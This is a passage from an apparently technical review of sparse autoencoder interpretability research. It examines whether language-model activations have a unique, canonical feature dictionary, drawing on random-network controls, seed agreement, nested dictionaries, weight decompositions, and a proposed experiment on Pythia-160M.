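On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found a best size. Among SAEs with the same test error, the one that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and less sparse ones had latents that looked like small fragments. The eight GPT-2 SAEs don't allow the same comparison because their errors differ. By the formula, the smallest needs 584 bits and the largest needs 1,035, but the largest also has a lower error. The best size may therefore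 depend on how much error we decide to tolerate.

Description length can also favour composed latents. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, and let $H(p)$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. Encoding one latent per feature takes $2H(0.10)=0.94$ bits per input. Three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", take slightly more, 0.95 bits, if A and B are independent, but only 0.86 bits if they occur together on 5% of inputs. By this standard, a combination as regular as Einstein's attributes may well justify its own latent.

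The answer also depends on the coding scheme. In the earlier example, 20% of inputs mention a dog, including the 5% that mention a labrador. Separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" take 1.01 bits, while latents for "other dogs" and "labrador" take 0.90, so the criterion favours absorption, as an L1 penalty does. A hierarchical code that specifies the breed only when the input mentions a dog takes 0.88 bits and keeps the general "dog" latent.

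A minimal dictionary is well defined only after someone has chosen the allowed error, the precision and the code. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) notes that choosing code lengths means choosing a probability model for the data. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) builds the description-length criterion into training by penalizing each dictionary vector's largest coefficient, so that using a vector at all adds to the penalty. The method also relies on an assumed prior.

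### Nested dictionaries

Instead of looking for one right size, Bussmann and colleagues train several sizes together. Their Matryoshka SAE minimises

$$\sum_i \|x-\hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ uses only the first $m_i$ latents. The early latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones, so a general latent can't leave its special cases to them.

One Matryoshka SAE, trained on Gemma-2 2B, has 65,536 latents and nested dictionaries starting at 2,048. With 40 active latents, it scored 0.05 on a measure of absorption based on words' first letters, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, and explained only slightly less variance (70% versus 72%). In a separate comparison at 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's vectors and 55% in the BatchTopK SAE's. How far latents decompose therefore depends on the training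 objective as well as on the network, which weakens the Einstein example as evidence about GPT-2 itself.

But nesting doesn't make the dictionary canonical. The smaller dictionaries are parts of the larger one by construction, so their agreement isn't evidence that the data determine them. The results also depend on the sizes the researchers choose. With three nested dictionaries instead of five, the results moved back towards BatchTopK. A more informative test would be to train nested SAEs with different sets of sizes and check whether the same general latents appear.

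Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a small core of latents that persists across training cycles. Over seven cycles, they repeatedly kept the latents with the most influence on Gemma-2 2B's next-token loss, and ended with 197 out of about 65,000. But they carried each core's encoder weights into the next cycle and froze them, so the latents' persistence is not independent evidence of a stable core.

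### Unknown size in the classical theorems

Most of the uniqueness theorems assume that the rival dictionary has the same number of vectors as the true one. Chen and colleagues' identifiability up to splitting is an exception. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* also relaxes the assumption, but only slightly. Let $m$ be the true size, $\bar m$ the size of the rival dictionary, and $r$ the number of observed groups of active features that each feature belongs to. The theorem requires

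$$\bar m\,(r-1)<m\,r,$$

and each surplus vector reduces the number of true vectors it guarantees by $r-1$. In the earlier ring of 4,096 features with $k=40$, each feature belongs to 40 groups. The rival dictionary can then have at most 105 surplus vectors, at which point the theorem guarantees the recovery of just one true vector. For any $k$ above 1, $r$ is at least 2, so the theorem never covers a dictionary twice the true size. Even if one of the GPT-2 SAEs had exactly the right size, the theorem would not apply to the next one in the series.

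The same theorem partly supports the idea of a minimal dictionary. Under its conditions, no dictionary smaller than the true one can fit the data with $k$-term codes, so one could in principle learn the true size by finding the smallest dictionary that fits. This requires knowing $k$, since the coloured shapes need six latents at $k=2$ and nine at $k=1$. The coefficients must also vary, because if colours and shapes always appear at the same strength, adding one vector to all the colours and subtracting it from all the shapes leaves every sum unchanged, and even the six-latent dictionary is not unique.

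*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) assumes an ideal number of concepts for each layer. An SAE with fewer latents must omit or mix concepts, and one with more has dead or redundant latents. But the ideal number depends on the level of detail chosen for the concepts, such as whether "dog" or each breed counts as one. If the error dropped to nearly zero at some dictionary size, the theorem would determine the number without such a choice, but in the GPT-2 series the error declines gradually.

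## Controls with random dictionaries and untrained networks

An SAE latent may have a convincing explanation or reappear in a second training run. Either result is evidence about what a network has learned only if latents from an untrained network would fail the same test. An SAE can pick up regularities in the text itself from any network that carries its input forward. With tens of thousands of latents, an SAE will also have some that match almost any given concept by chance.

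*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Standard statistical analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes such errors. The harder cases in interpretability are effects that are well above chance but also appear in a network with random weights.

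Shuffled data are a weaker control than random weights. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations, where the relevant concepts vary smoothly in space and time. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so every concept easily passed the shuffling test, whereas an untrained network also computes smooth functions. The researchers instead trained separate SAEs on untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations, and required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of the results from these controls.

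### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs trained on trained and random Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used TopK SAEs with $k=32$ and 64 times as many latents as dimensions. The Pythia models had either their trained weights, their weights from before training, or Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. One version of the noise kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word fragments at the model's input.

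They automatically generated explanations of 100 latents per SAE and scored each explanation by how well a language model could use it to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. The scores did carry some information, because they fell to near chance in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector.

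The gap was wider for small models, and Anthropic's researchers had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. Dictionary size may contribute to the trend. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, while the SAEs range from 32,768 latents for the smallest model to 262,144 for the largest, or about five per token. A latent that responds to a single token is easy to explain, and the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model had one for "trainers" and another for "papers". But size can't fully explain the trend, because the scores changed little when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary for Pythia-160M from 12,288 to 98,304 latents.

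One measure did separate the networks. Let $p_t$ be token $t$'s share of a latent's total activation over its strongest examples. The entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

is 0 for a latent that responds only to "trainers" and 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight tokens. In trained networks, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone proves little, since the control with fresh random vectors had consistently high values. What distinguished the trained networks was that some of their latents responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

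The main objection to this control is that a random network may preserve real structure in its input. If the input is a sparse sum $x=Dz$, a linear layer with weights $W$ turns it into

$$Wx=(WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse code in a new dictionary. If $W$ is invertible, the new dictionary even has the same spark, because $WDz=0$ exactly when $Dz=0$. An untrained layer can therefore inherit unique sparse codes from its input, and an SAE that recovers them has made no mistake.

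Random layers may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed both sparse sums and plain Gaussian vectors through a random two-layer network. SAEs could represent the two sets of outputs almost equally sparsely, although the inputs were very different. Heap and colleagues don't settle which mechanism matters more in transformers. Either way, their result limits what researchers can conclude from explanation scores, but it doesn't show that the latents of trained networks are meaningless.

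### Random parts inside the SAE

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. One baseline fixes the dictionary at random vectors and trains the rest of the SAE. Another fixes the encoder weights instead. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, lets each dictionary vector move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at or above 0.8.

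The experiments covered two layers of Gemma-2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with 32 times as many latents as dimensions and 500 million training tokens. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma with 160 active latents. Probing measures how accurately one or five latents predict a labelled concept. Causal editing measures whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts.

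| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explanations of the soft-frozen SAE's latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

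Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They cite a probing score from the frozen-decoder baseline and an editing score from the soft-frozen one, but neither baseline does well on both. Across all the models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines perform equally well, because there were only three runs per SAE.

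The frozen decoder in the table is also only partly random, because its vectors come from a distribution with the covariance of real activations. Uniformly random directions explained only 43% of the variance.

The editing score also has a high floor because it averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.49, while its fully trained counterpart scored 0.53. With so little range, similar scores can't show that two SAEs are equally good.

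The soft-frozen result looks the most damaging, but that dictionary has a lot of freedom. A vector at the limit has the form

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. A random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so training can give the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with whichever feature it likes. The best of 73,728 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baseline's performance to "vanishingly small adjustments" of random directions, yet the limit allows a turn of 37 degrees. Editing scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68 when they raised the limit to 0.95, and to 0.56 with uniformly random fixed directions, which suggests that the learned part matters.

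They chose the soft-frozen baseline because a normal SAE had explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, when most of its vectors had hardly moved. They suspect that SAEs mostly make efficient use of their random starting vectors. Agreement between runs is evidence that this isn't true of the final dictionary. If two runs start from unrelated vectors and both move as far toward the same $u$ as the 0.8 limit allows, the resulting vectors have a cosine similarity of only $0.6^2=0.36$. Song and colleagues measured an average of 0.79 for TopK SAEs of similar size on the same model, so those vectors must have moved much further. A soft-frozen SAE can pass the standard tests but would fail a comparison between seeds.

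### Good reconstruction with the wrong dictionary

The same paper tests SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Random vectors in 100 dimensions have spark 101, so nearly all the codes are unique. When the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance and the data evidently determined the dictionary.

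When features varied in frequency, TopK recovered 43% of them and the others 7–9%, with 71% of the variance explained. These percentages count rare and common features equally. If an SAE found exactly the most common 8% of features, it would cover about 55% of all feature occurrences, and if it found exactly the most common 43%, it would cover about 99%. TopK's result is therefore much better than it looks, at least for someone interested in typical inputs.

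Reconstruction is also easier in this test than in a language model. The test allows 20 active latents for 100 dimensions, while the Gemma SAEs had 160 for 2,304, about a third as many per dimension. A wrong dictionary would probably reconstruct Gemma's activations less well than it reconstructs the test data.

### Scoring latents as atomic units

Average scores can also hide defects in the latents that matter most. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed judging a dictionary by whether its latents form a set of "atomic interpretable units". Each latent should represent one concept, no two should represent the same one, and together they should cover all the concepts. No latent should be dead, and only a few should be active on any given input.

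Common explanation scores are poor tests of the one-concept requirement. Suppose a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on 0.01% of tokens. A random test sample will probably contain neither, so an explanation that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score by predicting no activation. Zhang and Wang show a language model three texts on which the latent has low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them using the explanation. Guessing succeeds one time in six. For all 80 synthetic latents they tested, this method scored the correct explanation higher than one with the high and medium cases reversed. Scores based only on whether the latent was active did so for at most 22 of the 80.

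They applied the method to more than 600 SAEs and grouped latents by their average share of total activation. The top quarter of latents averaged 61.8% correct rankings, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The gap was 5.9 points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK, but JumpReLU and Gated SAEs showed no significant gap. So latents with the largest share of activation seem to mix concepts slightly more often, though 35% of SAEs didn't show this pattern.

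The evidence on redundancy is stronger. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-parallel partners (cosine of at least 0.7) as the average active latent.

Some of these pairs split one direction between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active together only seven times, and separately 316 and 57 times. Their dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the network's activations had nearly the same effect on its output.

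If one run had learned the first latent in this pair and another run the second, the usual test of agreement between runs, with a threshold of 0.7, would count them as the same latent despite their different activations. Among near-parallel pairs in the wider benchmark, 21.5% were active in largely separate places. Lim and colleagues also compared activations, which helps prevent this error.

The atomic-unit criteria are useful for finding defects, but they don't replace an untrained control, because none of them tests what the network learned. A single-token latent from a random network could represent one concept perfectly well.

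### Agreement on trained and random networks

To support a claim that training gave a network a unique set of features, researchers need to compare the agreement between sparse autoencoder runs on the trained network with the agreement between runs on random versions of it. Rotating a dictionary is not enough. Lim and colleagues rotated one of their two dictionaries at random, which preserves every angle within it, and no latent then had a match above 0.7. This rules out crowding alone as the source of the original matches, but not regularities in the text, because rotation destroys those along with everything else the runs share.

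Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on activations from GPT-2 and from a randomly initialised copy, using different seeds for each. For GPT-2, a large group of latents was stable across seeds over a wide range of similarity thresholds. For the random copy, that group collapsed and most latents were unstable. Automatic explanations could still score highly for the random copy, so agreement between runs detected a difference that explanation scores could miss.

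This is the best evidence so far that agreement between seeds depends on what the network learned, but it covers only one model and one kind of random network. Heap and colleagues found that networks with noise matched to the trained weights resembled trained networks more than networks at initialisation did. A harder control would use that matched noise and keep the trained embeddings. If runs with different seeds still agreed, their shared latents could reflect the vocabulary more than what later layers compute.

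Dictionary size could matter too. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if these SAEs had 16,384 latents, as in the main experiment, they had too few to give each token its own latent. Random embeddings offer no natural way to group tokens, which may be why the runs disagreed. A dictionary larger than the vocabulary might recover the same single-token latents in every run, even from an untrained network.

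*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". Absorbed or mixed latents can recur in every run on a trained network and never appear on a random one, so this control does not rule them out. Adding partly trained checkpoints would make the comparison more informative, because they would show whether agreement between runs rises during training or is already high when the network has learned little beyond word frequencies.

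## What evidence would show that a canonical feature basis exists

The claim that a network has a canonical feature basis combines five claims: the network's activations have a sparse representation with little error, that representation is unique, it is complete, its parts do not decompose further, and the network computes with those parts. Any of these could be false while the others are true. For example, a representation can describe the activations accurately even if the network does not compute with its parts.

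Leask and colleagues define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic. Low error also matters, because the uniqueness theorems depend on it, and so does whether the network uses the units, because interpretability researchers want to explain what the network does.

| Part of the claim | Test | Expected if a canonical basis exists | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, with little error | Measure the error on new text for many values of $k$ and $m$ | Error drops close to zero at some $k$ far below $n$, and larger values add little | Error keeps falling gradually with every increase |
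| Unique | Compare the dictionaries and codes of the runs with the lowest loss | Both become nearly identical as the loss approaches its minimum | Clearly different dictionaries reach the same lowest loss |
| Complete | Insert latents from larger dictionaries and other runs | Above some size, no inserted latent reduces the error | New latents reduce the error at every size |
| Not decomposable | Remove one component of a latent's vector and track the effects on the network | All the latent's effects change together | Different components control different effects |
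| Used by the network | Change one latent's coefficient, and compare with equally large changes in other directions | Specific effects that match across runs | Random directions have equally specific effects |

A gradual fall in error is weaker evidence against a canonical basis than the table suggests. If a network had millions of features, most of them rare, each doubling of the dictionary would add some rarer ones and reduce the error a little. But the existing latents should then stay the same after each doubling. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared, much of the added capacity went to reworked versions of existing latents.

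### Agreement can be perfect and wrong

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Unless two directions have equal variance, it finds the same ones on every run, apart from sign. Suppose half of all inputs contain only the feature $(1,0)$ and the other half only $(0,1)$, both at strength 1. The principal components are $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The matched cosine similarity between runs is 1, yet neither component has an absolute cosine above 0.71 with either feature. An SAE with two latents, $k=1$ and no bias would recover both features exactly.

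The objection also applies to SAEs, even though PCA ignores sparsity and SAEs do not, because biases in SAE training can lead every run to the same wrong dictionary. An L1 penalty favours absorption, and too small a $k$ favours mixtures of features that occur together.

Song and colleagues can accept all of this, because they treat agreement as a prerequisite to settle before atomicity and completeness. The PCA example refutes only the stronger view that high agreement shows the features are correct.

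The other tests are also inconclusive on their own. A dictionary with one latent for every training example has almost no reconstruction error but explains nothing. Preserving the network's behaviour isn't enough either. Korznikov and colleagues replaced a language model's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much its predictions got worse. Their soft-frozen SAEs, whose dictionary vectors must stay within 37 degrees of random starting points, preserved the predictions about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better.

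### Comparing the losses of runs that disagree

Disagreement between training runs doesn't settle the question either, because training can fail even when the best solution is unique. In the example from Tang and colleagues where one latent merges two features, one run can stop at a loss of 1 while another reaches 0, so they disagree only because the first run failed. In the earlier example of mixed vectors, which a ReLU SAE without a sparsity penalty can learn, a wrong dictionary also reaches a loss of 0, so the objective has no unique solution.

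Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a real network, so the test requires comparing many runs with the same dictionary size, $k$ and loss function. Near a unique, well-conditioned minimum, the excess loss grows with the square of the angle between a learned vector and the best one. For small angles, 1 minus the cosine also grows with the square of the angle. The disagreement between two runs, measured as 1 minus the cosine, should therefore shrink roughly in proportion to their combined excess loss.

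Suppose pairs of runs with an error of 0.170 have an average matched similarity of 0.80, and pairs with an error of 0.166 have 0.84. A straight line through these points reaches full agreement at an error of 0.150. Longer training and restarts can then show whether runs can reach that error. If the best runs stop improving at 0.165, a unique minimum becomes an unlikely explanation. If agreement is the same for the best and worst runs, better optimisation probably won't remove the disagreement.

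Runs with equal losses could still be stuck at equally poor solutions. To check this, one can pool the latents of two runs, keep the $m$ that together give the lowest error, and continue training. If the merged SAE does better than both originals, neither was optimal. If repeated merging brings no improvement, the two dictionaries are probably tied for best. Gerasimov and colleagues also built pooled dictionaries, but selected latents by how often they recurred, so their results don't show whether the original runs were optimal.

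Comparing different designs in this way would be misleading, because a new encoder changes which solutions are available as well as how close training gets to the best one. This applies to the Pythia-160M result, where the five-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues had both the lowest error and the lowest agreement.

Even a unique minimum might not be the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in synthetic tests that when $k$ is too small, mixed features can have a lower error than the true ones. Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of the true dictionary, but this bound is lower than the loss of an SAE that always outputs zero only if the largest cosine between features is below $1/F$, where $F$ is the number of features. For 4,096 features the limit is 0.00024, while the largest cosine among that many random directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.2.

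### Looking for units in the weights

SAEs describe activations, but the network computes with its weights, so some researchers look for the units in the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires a network's components to add up to its original weights. Each input should also need as few components as possible, and each component should involve as little of the network as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter causal test and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

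Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Piece $c$ measures the activation along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. As in an SAE dictionary, there can be more pieces than dimensions. On each input, the method marks some pieces as necessary. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, must not change the output much. Training includes combinations chosen to change the output the most.

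This requirement discourages feature splitting. Suppose the network performs some computation in a plane, and the method covers that plane with 20 narrow pieces, marking only one as necessary on any input. When the test leaves several of the other 19 on, the outputs add up to the wrong vector. SAE training doesn't test for this because it always keeps all the inactive latents off.

Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in their main run. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction quality. One would expect such a plateau if the list of units were complete. Transcoders used nearly all their latents at both dictionary sizes tested, about 4,000 and 32,000, and the GPT-2 SAEs showed no comparable plateau.

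But different seeds gave different pieces. The average cosine similarity between a vector and its nearest match in another run was 0.48 for $u_c$ and 0.52 for $v_c$, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the model's final output, and these scored only 0.44, so much of the gap may come from the training objective rather than the choice to decompose weights.

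The low similarity also makes another result from Bushnaq and colleagues harder to interpret. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents for one kind of transcoder. They treat this as evidence against splitting, but the figure would also be low if many pieces had no match. The plateau is better evidence because it doesn't depend on matching.

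Their comparison also shows how much a causal result can depend on the test. Some transcoders raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the model's original activations, as in training. When each received activations that the earlier transcoders had altered, the increase was 2.9 to 3.5. The weight pieces raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. Units that the network uses should hold up under interventions they were not trained on.

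### Is there only one correct explanation?

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. They suspect that many different sets of components could be equally faithful to the network, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) found this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

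Méloux and colleagues found that two candidate algorithms both passed a strict causal test on the same network. The test replaces part of the network's internal state with the state from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They also found many subnetworks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each one.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could rule out competing explanations. A language model has far more inputs but also far more subnetworks, so it's unclear whether the ambiguity would grow or shrink with scale.

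More data can't always remove this ambiguity, as an example by Squires and Ravikumar shows. Suppose an observation is $u$ half the time and $v$ half the time. Two equally common concepts could explain this, one always producing $u$ and the other always producing $v$. Or concept $a$ could occur three-quarters of the time and produce $u$ in two-thirds of cases and $v$ in the rest, while concept $b$ occurs one-quarter of the time and always produces $v$. Both explanations predict the same observations, so choosing between them requires an assumption about which explanations are permitted.

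The two explanations differ in how much variation counts as noise, and SAE users make a similar choice when they set $k$. With $k=40$, whatever the SAE leaves out counts as error, while with $k=200$, latents represent some of it. A uniqueness theorem could hold for each SAE without showing which is right.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether networks have one natural decomposition, independent of what a researcher wants to explain. It recommends judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. These views are partly compatible, because several explanations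 could fit a network equally well.

### What researchers conclude about canonical features

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, not a full list of the features a model uses. They think researchers can divide these categories again, so there is no final level. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and suggest looking for them with other methods.

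Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They think the right design and training can produce high agreement between runs, and they want researchers to report this agreement as a standard measure of SAE quality. This is partly because outsiders, who can't check an SAE trained on private data, need other evidence that its latents are not accidents of one run.

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some applications. They argue that if two SAEs give different candidate mechanisms, they can't both be correct. That holds only if both SAEs are meant to give a complete list of mechanisms at the same level of detail. For example, an SAE with one "dog" latent and an SAE with a latent for each breed can both be correct.

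Some of these differences come from researchers' different purposes. To change one behaviour, a researcher only needs a latent with a specific effect. Reusing labels from an earlier SAE requires agreement between runs. Verifying that a model will never lie, a hope Paulo and Belrose mention, would require a complete list of features.

Researchers also disagree about whether better training would eliminate the differences between runs. Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed less as SAEs grew, while Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation causes most of the remaining differences.

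### A feasible experiment

A single experiment could address most of these questions by combining many runs, several dictionary sizes and designs, random controls and interventions. Pythia-160M would be a good model to use because it is small and several groups have already trained SAEs on it. Nelson and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents on 512 million tokens in about four hours, including running the language model.

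Training twenty seeds for each combination of three sizes (4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents) and three designs (TopK, signed TopK and ReLU with an L1 penalty) would require 180 runs. At the speed Nelson and colleagues report, the 60 smallest would take about 240 hours, and the larger ones would take longer. Each seed should also change the order of the training data. Lim and colleagues kept the order fixed, as most earlier studies did, and note that this probably makes latents easier to match. Training should continue until agreement between runs stops improving, which can happen long after the loss has levelled off.

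The choice of $k$ needs a separate, smaller test. For Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents recurred in all three runs at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and only 3% at $k=256$. A dictionary in general position would still have unique codes at $k=256$, since the activations have 512 dimensions. Most latents were almost never active at $k=256$, but only about 16% of the rest recurred. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that most SAEs use too small a $k$, current training may give poor agreement between runs at the values of $k$ that avoid mixed features.

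For each run, researchers would record the final loss, the dictionary and the codes on the same new texts. They would also compute the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix for the latents active on pairs of inputs, which the average measure of approximate RIP does not capture. If these eigenvalues are well above zero, near-linear dependence among the latents that the SAE uses is unlikely to explain why codes differ between runs.

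The controls would repeat a smaller set of runs on partly trained copies of the model and on random networks that keep the trained token embeddings but have matched noise in place of the other weights.

For the interventions, researchers would remove a latent's contribution from the activations, separately remove that of its match from another run, and compare how each removal changes the model's next-token predictions on the same texts. The usual matching threshold is too loose for this comparison. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, two removed vectors with equal coefficients differ by 77% of their length, and at 0.9 they still differ by 45%. The test therefore needs controls that remove equally large components along random directions in the same subspace.

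Running 20 seeds on larger models would take a lot of compute. As a partial substitute, Lim and colleagues trained a classifier that uses six statistics from a single run to predict whether a latent will recur in other runs. After training on Pythia-70M, it ranked a recurring latent above a non-recurring one 82% of the time on Pythia-410M, almost as often as a classifier trained on Pythia-410M itself (83%). On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics for that model. The classifier could help choose which latents to test in a large model, but its predictions can't replace additional runs as evidence.

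The strongest evidence for a canonical basis would be near-perfect agreement among the lowest-loss runs, with the same latents recurring across sizes and designs and having the same specific effects on the network. That would imply that the differences Paulo and Belrose found came from imperfect training. But if the random networks gave similar agreement, the shared latents might reflect regularities in the text.

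Song and colleagues' position would be weaker if the best runs had equal losses, merging them did not improve the result, and their dictionaries still differed. Any further agreement would then have to come from added constraints, which amounts to choosing a convention. If interventions on shared subspaces still had the same effects in every run, the canonical units could be subspaces instead of single vectors.

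If dictionaries of the same size agreed closely but their latents changed from one size to the next, that would support Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a size for the task. Latents that stayed the same above some size would count against that advice. If latents recurred reliably but removing them had effects no more specific than removing random directions, the case for looking for a canonical basis in the weights would be stronger.

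A mixed result seems more likely than any of these, because some latents already recur in almost every run while others almost never do. The latents that recur might pass every test while the rare ones fail several. Researchers could then call individual latents canonical, but not the whole dictionary.
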